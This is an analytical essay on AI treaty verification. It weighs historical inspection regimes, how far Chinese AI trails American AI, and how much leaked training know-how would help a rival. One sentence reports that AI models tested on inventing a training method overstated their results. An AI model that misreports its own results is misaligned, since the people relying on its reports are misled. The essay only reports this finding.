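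In exchange, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had produced the banned Pershing 2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*. Each side also received a yearly quota of short-notice visits to listed sites. Reagan assured the Senate, in a message reproduced in FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, that these visits would protect American and allied forces not covered by the treaty. But the official defense of the treaty in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* conceded that the Soviets might still be able to hide a missile.

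Equal inspection rules exposed the Soviet Union more than the United States because the Soviets had more missiles and kept them in more places. In the first round of inspections, American teams carried out 114 inspections at Soviet missile sites and Soviet teams carried out 31 at American ones, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. In AI, equal rules would likewise expose a state with more data centers to more inspections, whether or not its models were better.

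### The biological weapons protocol

In 2001 the United States turned down a set of inspections that its European allies supported. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required annual declarations by laboratories and plants that could make such weapons, routine visits to those sites, and investigations of suspected violations. On July 25, 2001, American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations in Geneva that his government would not support the draft, even with changes.

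Part of his case in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was the leader's objection that the United States had more secrets at risk than anyone else because it had the largest biodefense program of any country at the talks. Its companies also had trade secrets that a visitor might learn without opening a file. A plant's total capacity hints at how much the company expects to sell, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can show why it produces more cheaply than its competitors. The draft rules let companies cover sensitive items, but companies could never be sure what inspectors had inferred from what they could still see.

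Other delegations had less to lose and said so. Mahley quoted one that wanted to delete the references to commercial secrets from the text. It said these secrets were "the concern of only a few advanced countries", while national security secrets concerned everyone.

American drug companies were willing to accept declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but they opposed the routine visits. A badly handled visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994 had made them warier. The Defense Department and the CIA had secret biodefense research to protect.

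Besides warning about leaks, Mahley argued that the inspections would not work. The United States had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that might be relevant, and almost any laboratory of some size could be turned to weapons work. Most visits would take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating. His government had considered even the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that they would still miss too much. If he was right, even a very small leak was not worth accepting, so this case is weak evidence of how large a leak a leading power would accept in return for inspections that worked.

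Many people thought the US was wrong to reject the protocol. Washington's review found 37 serious problems with the draft, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but other countries considered it a reasonable balance between access and secrecy. Two weeks before the rejection, former US ambassador James Leonard told Congress that the protocol would make the country safer despite its flaws. His view appears alongside Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, by three British-based specialists (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), calls the decision a huge mistake in its subtitle.

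An earlier decision is better evidence that leaks mattered. In 1991, the West had only recently learned of an enormous illegal Soviet germ weapons program, so the benefit of inspection was about as clear as it would ever be. Yet the United States, then the leader, opposed stronger monitoring that would have let it inspect Russian laboratories. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet program Coe and Vaynman cite, concluded that it did so mainly to protect its own biodefense work.

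The drug industry's demands for limits on access also weakened the protocol's inspections, which gave officials more reason to doubt that inspectors would catch anyone. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects a similar loop in AI, in which fear of espionage restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents use that doubt to demand more access than anyone will grant. He also points out that ordinary politics helped to defeat the protocol. For example, some governments wanted export controls abolished as part of the deal, a dispute that had little to do with inspection. The talks might well have failed even without Mahley's opposition.

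### Weaker states and what they hid

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the side that refused inspections. It was behind the United States in most military technology, so if fear of losing know-how were the main obstacle, it should have been more willing than the United States to accept them. It rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights, and then his proposals to verify a nuclear test ban and an end to production of bomb material. Each time it called the inspections espionage.

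Soviet resistance to inspection was more than habit or ideology. Coe and Vaynman note that in 1959 the Soviets accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they had no military secrets to expose. That year the Soviets also told the United Nations that inspectors might use what they saw against the host's security until disarmament was complete, and suggested opening more sites as disarmament proceeded.

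American analysts understood the Soviet fear of inspection fairly well. A secret 1963 paper written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviets were mainly worried about targeting. They had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and protected them partly by keeping their locations secret. Inspectors travelling around the country might learn enough to help the United States destroy the missiles in a first strike. The paper also concluded that Soviet leaders did not want any authority on their territory that they did not control.

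The test ban talks of that year ended in a dispute over how many on-site inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that neither figure came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. But the difference did affect the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 unexplained tremors a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Their chance of reaching at least one test site is 28 percent with three visits and 55 percent with seven.

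The two sides never closed the gap and also disagreed about procedures. They signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

A year later, neither side wanted inspections. The United States had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected, but American officials privately did not want them either. Checks on re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have shown the Soviets how American warheads and decoys worked. The United States, which was ahead, worried about revealing its know-how, while the Soviets worried about revealing targets. By the time of the first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, each side could photograph the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite,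 without inspections. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves, which satellites could not reliably count.

When the Soviet position on inspections changed in the mid-1980s, it became clear that part of the secrecy had protected reputations. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspections had basically been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Gorbachev had his own reason to welcome inspectors, because they could give him a better view of what his generals and arms factories were doing.

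A strong state can be just as anxious to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its army and air force partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty on "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and France would have valued that promise less had it known about the shortage. The United States also did not want Japan to learn too much about its defenses in the Philippines.

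The worst case was Iraq in the 1990s. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled his personal security, which had also been in charge of hiding the weapons. He had reason to suspect the inspectors, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

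The follower in an AI agreement could have similar fears. A count of its chips might show that it had fewer than its rival believed, or that it had smuggled many of them. Its refusal to admit inspectors would then be weak evidence that it was breaking the rules, and no evidence that inspections favored the leader.

### Inspections that protected industrial secrets

In two large inspection systems, negotiators took the fear of industrial espionage seriously and found a way around it.

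The first case was nuclear inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments were negotiating in the late 1960s. The treaty would require states without nuclear weapons, but not those that already had them, to open their civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with the American one, which was ahead. Officials and companies in both countries complained that inspectors, some of whom might come from competing nations, would steal their industrial processes while American plants stayed closed.

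The complaint was about unequal inspection, and the United States answered it by offering to be inspected too. On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the country would open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA once the treaty's safeguards applied, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. If the leakage objection is right, the United States was volunteering for the larger loss, because no country had more civil nuclear know-how to expose.

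He could do so because the inspectors needed to know so little. Nuclear safeguards work largely like bookkeeping. The inspector starts with the material in a plant at the beginning of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550. If inspectors find 548, they have to decide whether the missing two kilograms are a measurement error or a theft. They don't need to know how the plant works to do this sum. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 therefore limited routine inspections to certain strategic points in each plant, let states reject individual inspectors, and required the IAEA to protect commercial secrets.

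West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Johnson's offer was partly symbolic, since the American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1980 and the agency has inspected just a few of the eligible plants. The espionage complaint may not have been entirely sincere, because some politicians in West Germany and Japan wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

Limiting inspectors to declared material at agreed points also had a serious drawback. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly in buildings close to reactors that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for broader access, which included new provisions to protect secrets.

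The second case is the chemical industry. In 1984, while governments were negotiating what became the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the Soviet Union could then get into any secret American facility just by lodging a complaint. They also thought the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself. According to a source Coe and Vaynman cite, it had sometimes made such proposals, confident that the Soviets would refuse.

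The convention, which took effect in 1997, settled the matter with managed access. When another member suspects a violation and demands a challenge inspection, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It can limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. If it withholds full access, it must make a reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

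American chemical companies helped draft these arrangements. FAS said their involvement was a great advantage and blamed the Clinton administration for not recruiting the biotechnology industry in the same way. Mahley thought chemical inspections worked for another reason. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, with equipment that a visitor can recognize. In this respect, the largest AI data centers are more like chemical plants than biology laboratories. But a chemist can test a sample for one substance and ignore the rest, and there is no equally simple test for a training log.

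It is still uncertain how well managed access would hold up in a real dispute. Chemical weapons inspectors have made thousands of routine visits, but in the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection. The United States also passed a law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

### The value of stolen atomic secrets

Soviet atomic espionage is the best-documented example of what a follower can do with acquired know-how, which none of these cases shows. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Other spies supplied more. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

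In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet bomb program 18 months or more. Historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which would mean that its spies saved two or three years. Stalin ordered a full-scale program in August 1945, and it took four years. On these estimates, espionage shortened the work by between a quarter and two-fifths.

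That is a lot, but less than one might expect from such a complete leak. The Soviet Union had the bomb design but was short of uranium. Its first reactor for making plutonium started up only in 1948, and the test followed about a year later. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen information, since it might have been wrong or planted. And the most useful fact, that a bomb would work, had been public since Hiroshima.

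Theft of designs is a poor proxy for inspection, so the figure of two or three years does not carry over to AI. Fuchs worked inside the project, understood the work, and could choose what to pass on. An inspector is a known foreigner with an escort, who sees what the host has had time to prepare. This suggests that inspectors would learn much less than Fuchs did. But other differences could make inspection more useful to a rival. Inspectors return year after year, with the host's permission. A method for training AI models may also be short enough to remember, and a follower that already has enough chips could try it the following week, without the mining that a bomb program requires.

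### What the coded datasets add

Individual cases can mislead, because historians tend to study the dramatic ones. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, maintains a database covering 31 arms control agreements. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 people to spend two days searching the data for lessons for AI.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on how intensively the parties verified it. The score combined six features, such as the number of different checks, how deep inspectors could go, and whether a state could delay or refuse a visit. The strategic arms treaties START I (59) and New START (57) scored highest, followed by the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher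 on average, but with many exceptions.

Wan and colleagues credit the strictest regimes to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had the same incentive to demand rigorous checks and the same ability to insist on them. If they are right, a country will have trouble securing strict inspection of a rival without accepting it too. It is unclear whether a leader and a follower in AI are symmetrical enough for such a regime. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation, because inspectors went to Iran but not to the countries it negotiated with, and Iran received sanctions relief in return. One-sided inspection is evidently possible if the inspecting side offers something in exchange. The scores also depend on weights that the team chose, so small differences between treaties mean little.

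Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 verification mechanisms in the same agreements and recorded who did the inspecting. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies were more common in agreements with many members. They accounted for about a fifth of all mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data. Two rivals have thus very rarely used a common inspectorate of the kind Coe and Vaynman suggested.

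The datasets can't show which side inspections expose. They include only agreements that governments signed, so they omit the 1964 freeze and the biological weapons protocol, where the fear of exposure was strongest. The scores also don't record who objected during the talks, or why. The only evidence on that is the history of perhaps ten well-studied cases, most of them from one rivalry. American archives are also far more open than Soviet ones, so historians know more about what American officials privately feared.

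Even a well-documented objection to inspections may be a pretext, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can blame the inspectors. A demand for inspections can also be a pretext, as when American hard-liners called for them in the hope that the Soviets would refuse. The biological weapons protocol is probably the closest precedent for AI, because the leader's secrets were largely commercial and were kept in the same buildings as the evidence. But no inspector ever made a visit under it, so nobody knows how much inspectors would have learned.

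## How much a follower could gain from leaked know-how

No AI inspector has carried a training method home to a rival country, so there is no record of what such a leak would be worth. But researchers have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones and how quickly training methods improve, and these figures give a rough idea of what the follower could gain. A leak worth two years of progress would be a much better reason to refuse inspectors than a leak worth two weeks.

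### The gap between published models

Researchers measure the gap by taking a good Chinese model and finding when an American model first scored as well. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed. Many studies therefore compare open models with closed ones, and readers treat the result as a rough comparison of the two countries.

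*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, it compares the day the weights became public with the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

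The estimate of about three months depends on when the gap is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, says Moonshot had already launched the model on October 24, which would make the gap 53 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a model can trail for reasons unrelated to its country.

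In hacking, the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the same kind of comparison in October 2026 to an index of cybersecurity skill kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. These larger figures are probably the more worrying ones, since a leader has most to fear from a rival's cyberweapons.

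The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions already on the internet. If so, tests with public questions make the follower look closer to the leader than it is.

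The gap hasn't moved steadily in one direction either. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the model of that name, which Moonshot released that July, narrowed the gap to perhaps three to five months, from earlier estimates of six to nine. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

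### Models that outsiders have not seen

All of these comparisons use publicly available models, but developers have better ones internally. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives figures on the company's models that AI companies rarely share. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists the scores of three unreleased models on Anthropic's internal index of ability: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the best model available to customers, scored 179.4.

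In other words, Anthropic had a stronger model in September than the one it released in November. This hidden lead can be estimated from the same figures. Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points between June and November, or 1.9 a month. At that rate, the 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model represent 3.6 months of progress. The unreleased models improved faster, by 3.5 points a month, and at that rate the lead is two months. If Chinese developers had nothing comparable in reserve, the true gap would be two to four months wider than Raschka's.

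Chinese developers may well have better models than the ones they have released. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) noted that they seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves. Nobody has published scores for those models.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap between two developers' models would not measure the gap in their know-how. A developer with few chips may know everything its rival knows and still have a worse model, so the gap between their models would overstate what it could learn from inspectors. If a developer trained its model on answers from its rival's model, it may have a good model without knowing how to make one from scratch, and the gap would understate what it could learn.

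### Chips or methods

If a lack of chips holds China back, leaked methods are worth less to it. Anthropic has given two seemingly contradictory answers on whether chips are the main constraint. In December 2025 its head of national security policy, Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He said that of energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lagged only on compute. He added that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

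A year later Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, had accounted for most of the growth in model abilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

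Anthropic has an interest in both statements. It competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so export controls hurt its rivals and do it little harm. Kaplan was arguing with OpenAI about how to measure progress, and Anthropic had been asking since June for laws to apply at a lower threshold of training compute. A company also looks better when it credits its success to its own ingenuity.

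The two statements can be reconciled. Chhabra was talking about what a government can control, and it can stop a shipment of chips more easily than an idea. Kaplan was explaining where recent gains came from, and added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers find better methods by trying many out, which takes a lot of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described AI companies using much of their compute for experiments that show which training recipes work before they start a long and costly run. The *2028* paper likewise called better methods a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it.

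This distinction hurts the leader, because a leak gives the follower the results of the experiments without the follower having to run them. The hundred thousand chips in the opening example complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The same number of chips at a quarter of the speed need 116 days, which is slow but feasible. A follower with worse chips could therefore use a leaked recipe for a model of this size even if it lacked the computing power to discover the recipe itself.

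A shortage of chips makes some leaks more valuable to the follower, because they spare it experiments it barely has the computing power to run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If both countries devoted the same share to experiments, a search that took American developers one month would take Chinese developers seven, though Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which would shorten this.

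A shortage of computing power makes other leaks less valuable to a follower that can do only small training runs, because many methods help more in larger ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient in runs of 10^17.

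### A leak measured in months

The efficiency of a training method is the inverse of the compute it needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI defines progress in AI software roughly this way, as better algorithms or data reducing the compute needed for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

This makes it possible to express a leak in months. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, it grows by r^t in t years. A leaked method that improves efficiency by a factor m is worth the time that ordinary progress would take to do the same, so r^t = m, and

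months gained = 12 × ln m / ln r

With m = 2 and r = 6, this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.792, or about 4.6 months. The table shows the result for different leak sizes and speeds of progress.

| Gain in efficiency from the leak | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 6× a year | Progress of 36× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.0 month | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.25× | 2.4 months | 1.5 months | 0.7 months |
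| 2× | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 4× | 15.1 months | 9.3 months | 4.6 months |

The sixfold estimate is quite uncertain, so the table includes columns on either side of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three other estimates, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halves every eight, six or seven and a half months. These are close to the first column. According to the essay, their agreement is a coincidence, since two concern the cost of training models and the third the cost of running them, and both training estimates are misleading.

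In the last column, progress is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, to allow for a recent speedup. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text, before the later training that turns them into assistants, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also lower this measure, and general ability has not sped up as much, so the finding does not mean that methods are improving seven times faster. But if methods are improving faster than in 2025, any particular secret is worth fewer months than the middle column shows.

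*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates how a method's benefit can depend on compute. In its made-up numbers, a method improves efficiency 4 times in a run of 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times in a run of 10^20. If the gain changes smoothly in between, then at the sixfold rate the method is worth 9.3 months to a follower that can train at the larger size, 7.6 months to one with a tenth of that compute, 5.8 months to one with a hundredth, and less than three weeks to one limited to runs of 10^20. A follower with a tenth of the compute would therefore still get most of this method's benefit.

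A follower also can't gain more months from leaked methods than it is behind in methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer three months behind in methods alone is less efficient by a factor of 6^(3/12), or about 1.6. At six and a half months, the factor is 2.6. A single leaked method that doubled efficiency would therefore more than close a three-month gap. Either inspectors are unlikely to find any one method that good, or Chinese developers are further behind in methods than they appear from their models and make up the difference in some other way.

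A gain of 4.6 months is also temporary. Suppose an inspector brings home a method in the winter that the follower would have found itself in the spring. The follower is ahead of its old schedule until the spring, and after that it keeps only the benefit of whatever it did with the better model in the meantime. Those few months could be quite important for cyberweapons.

Knowing how to improve training data may be worth more to a follower than knowing how to design models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and settings. If the same is true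 in the leading laboratories, a visitor who memorized a model design would leave with the less valuable kind of know-how. The data itself is too large to memorize, but the rules for choosing and filtering it might fit on a few pages.

Their test covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems well. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, according to the figures 凤凰网 took from Kaplan's post, but the first scored 130 on Anthropic's index and the last scored 140.5. The improvement must have come mostly from the later training. Recipes for that stage are therefore also valuable know-how, but no public experiment shows how much they contribute to efficiency.

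### Knowing that a method exists

A visitor might learn only that a rival has a certain kind of method, not how it works. Even that would help, because a follower that knows a method exists can stop searching elsewhere. The news of Hiroshima helped Soviet bomb scientists in this way.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 7, 2026) gives some indirect evidence of how much leaked know-how could help a follower. Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had no prior exposure to the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Fable achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models with prior exposure to the method did better, but they did not fully solve the task either.

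This is consistent with a hint helping a lot but cannot prove it, because the models that knew of the method were also newer and might have done better without the hint. A cleaner test would give the same model the task with and without the hint. It is also unclear how far the result applies to human researchers, who may be better at searching on their own and so need a hint less. The newer models failed to finish the task, which is some evidence against a large benefit, since it suggests that much of the work remains after learning about a method.

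A product release can give competitors the same hint as a spy. When OpenAI released models trained to reason at length before answering, every competitor learned, without any inspection, that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon released its own reasoning model, R1, and Interconnects says it moved faster than many American companies. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the closed model it matched.

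### The leaks that already exist

China already learns from American laboratories in several ways, and the leader should blame inspection only for what it adds to them.

The most disputed way for a follower to gain know-how is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

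Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's improvement came from its own innovations in model design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses, which would be odd if Chinese models depended entirely on copying. This is a fair argument against total dependence, but it doesn't establish how much Moonshot had collected earlier or how well the defenses worked.

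How much Chinese inspectors could learn depends on who is right in this dispute. If the American official is right, Chinese engineers know less than one would guess from their models, and inspectors would see a lot that is new to them. If Moonshot is right, its engineers already know most of what they need, and inspectors would learn less. So an American who thinks that China copies everything should worry more about inspectors than one who thinks that China innovates.

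Distillation and inspection also reveal different things. Distillation transfers some of a finished model's abilities, but not the methods or data behind them, and it works only on models the follower can access. It can keep a follower close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to get ahead. An inspector who saw a training log would learn about methods, possibly for a model still months from release. This difference is the best argument for treating inspection as a new danger rather than a small addition to the danger from distillation.

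Published research spreads methods in both directions between leaders and followers. Moonshot has published experiments in which a technique used in Kimi K3 matched the performance of a standard design with 20 percent less training compute. That 1.25-fold gain is worth about six weeks at the sixfold rate, and American developers can use the technique for free. Leading developers keep more to themselves, but they still publish some sensitive information when they see a reason to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures in November, and Kaplan responded with figures of his own. Pachocki admitted that his would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

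Engineers carry know-how from one employer to another, sometimes across borders. They understand the work they did, know which experiments failed, and can answer questions for years, so one experienced engineer is probably worth more to a rival than many escorted visits. Chhabra told the Senate that the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals. Openness to that talent also means that some people will take home what they have learned.

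Hackers could take more than any of these, because a thief inside a company's network could copy a model's weights and read the training code at leisure. There is no public count of how often this happens. A leader that has not secured its laboratories against hackers has little to gain from keeping inspectors out, because its rival can get the same files more easily by hacking.

### What inspection would add

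A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how inspection would combine with these other channels. Suppose that the leader finds ten new methods a year and that each improves efficiency 1.2 times, for a total gain of about sixfold a year. The follower gets every method six months late, by reading, hiring, copying or doing its own research, so it always lacks the five newest.

If inspectors bring home one in ten new methods as soon as the leader discovers them, the follower lacks 4.5 methods on average instead of five, and the gap shrinks from 6 months to 5.4, or by about 18 days. If the follower needs two months to hear of a method and put it to use, the gain falls to 12 days. If inspectors brought home half of the new methods immediately, the gap would shrink by three months.

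In this model, the share of the gap that closes equals the share of methods that leak. It does not grow with each year of inspections, because the follower would have learned last year's secrets by now anyway. The concern that small leaks will add up over a long treaty is therefore weaker for know-how that spreads quickly than for anything the follower would not otherwise get for years.

The model leaves out two effects that would favor the follower. A leaked method may help the follower find others, particularly now that AI models do a growing part of the research and better models do it better. The follower also has some methods that the leader lacks, so it could in principle overtake the leader by adding the leader's methods to its own.

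American developers think some of their know-how is worth protecting, even if secrecy reduces public trust. In November 2026, METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other developers. The company had let METR's staff see the evidence and objected only to others reading it. It could not show such evidence to inspectors from a rival state without revealing it to that rival.

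China could gain more from inspections if the American lead grew. The *2028* paper argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. If inspections revealed one method in ten, they would then save China between five and ten weeks. The gain could be larger, because with the other channels closed, a larger share of what China learned would have to come through the inspectors.

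## What each target of inspection gives away

The follower gains weeks if its inspectors learn a tenth of the leader's new training methods, and months if they learn half. Which is more likely depends mostly on what the treaty lets them examine.

Most proposals start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers cannot build advanced models without it. Chips are also easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, because a training method fits on a memory stick and electricity has many other uses.

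### Seven possible targets

The table lists the targets roughly from least to most revealing. The last column is an inference from what each side has to hide, not a measurement.

| Target | Rule it can check | What else it reveals | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center location and power | Each side declares all its large AI sites | Military targets, weak points in the power grid, speed of construction | About even, or the follower if it relies on hidden sites |
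| Chip counts | A cap on the computing power a state owns | Shortages, smuggled chips, spare capacity for a crisis | The follower |
| Total training compute | Notice of training runs above a threshold, or a cap on them | How efficient the developer's methods are, once its model is public | The leader, slightly |
| Type of workload | No large training runs at a given site | How a developer divides its chips between research and customers | The leader, slightly |
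| Fingerprints of model weights | The model in use is the one that passed the tests | How many models exist and when they change | About even, or the leader if the equipment leaks the weights |
| Safety test results | No release of a model with a dangerous ability | What unreleased models can do, and gaps in their safeguards | The leader |
| Training code and data | Almost any rule on how developers build models | The know-how itself | The leader, by far |

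The first two targets concern places and quantities, and the leader has no special reason to worry about revealing these. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a list of the chips a company owns much less sensitive than a record of how it uses them. They concede that an enemy could use the list to choose what to attack, but the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

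Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect more resistance from armed forces that come to depend on AI chips. They suggest research on data centers built into containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the owner moved them to a secret location.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the weights. An inspector can therefore compare fingerprints to check whether the model now serving customers is the one that passed a safety test. The code itself gives away very little, but fingerprints are below the top of the table because equipment that the inspectors trust has to read the weights to calculate them, and that equipment could be compromised.

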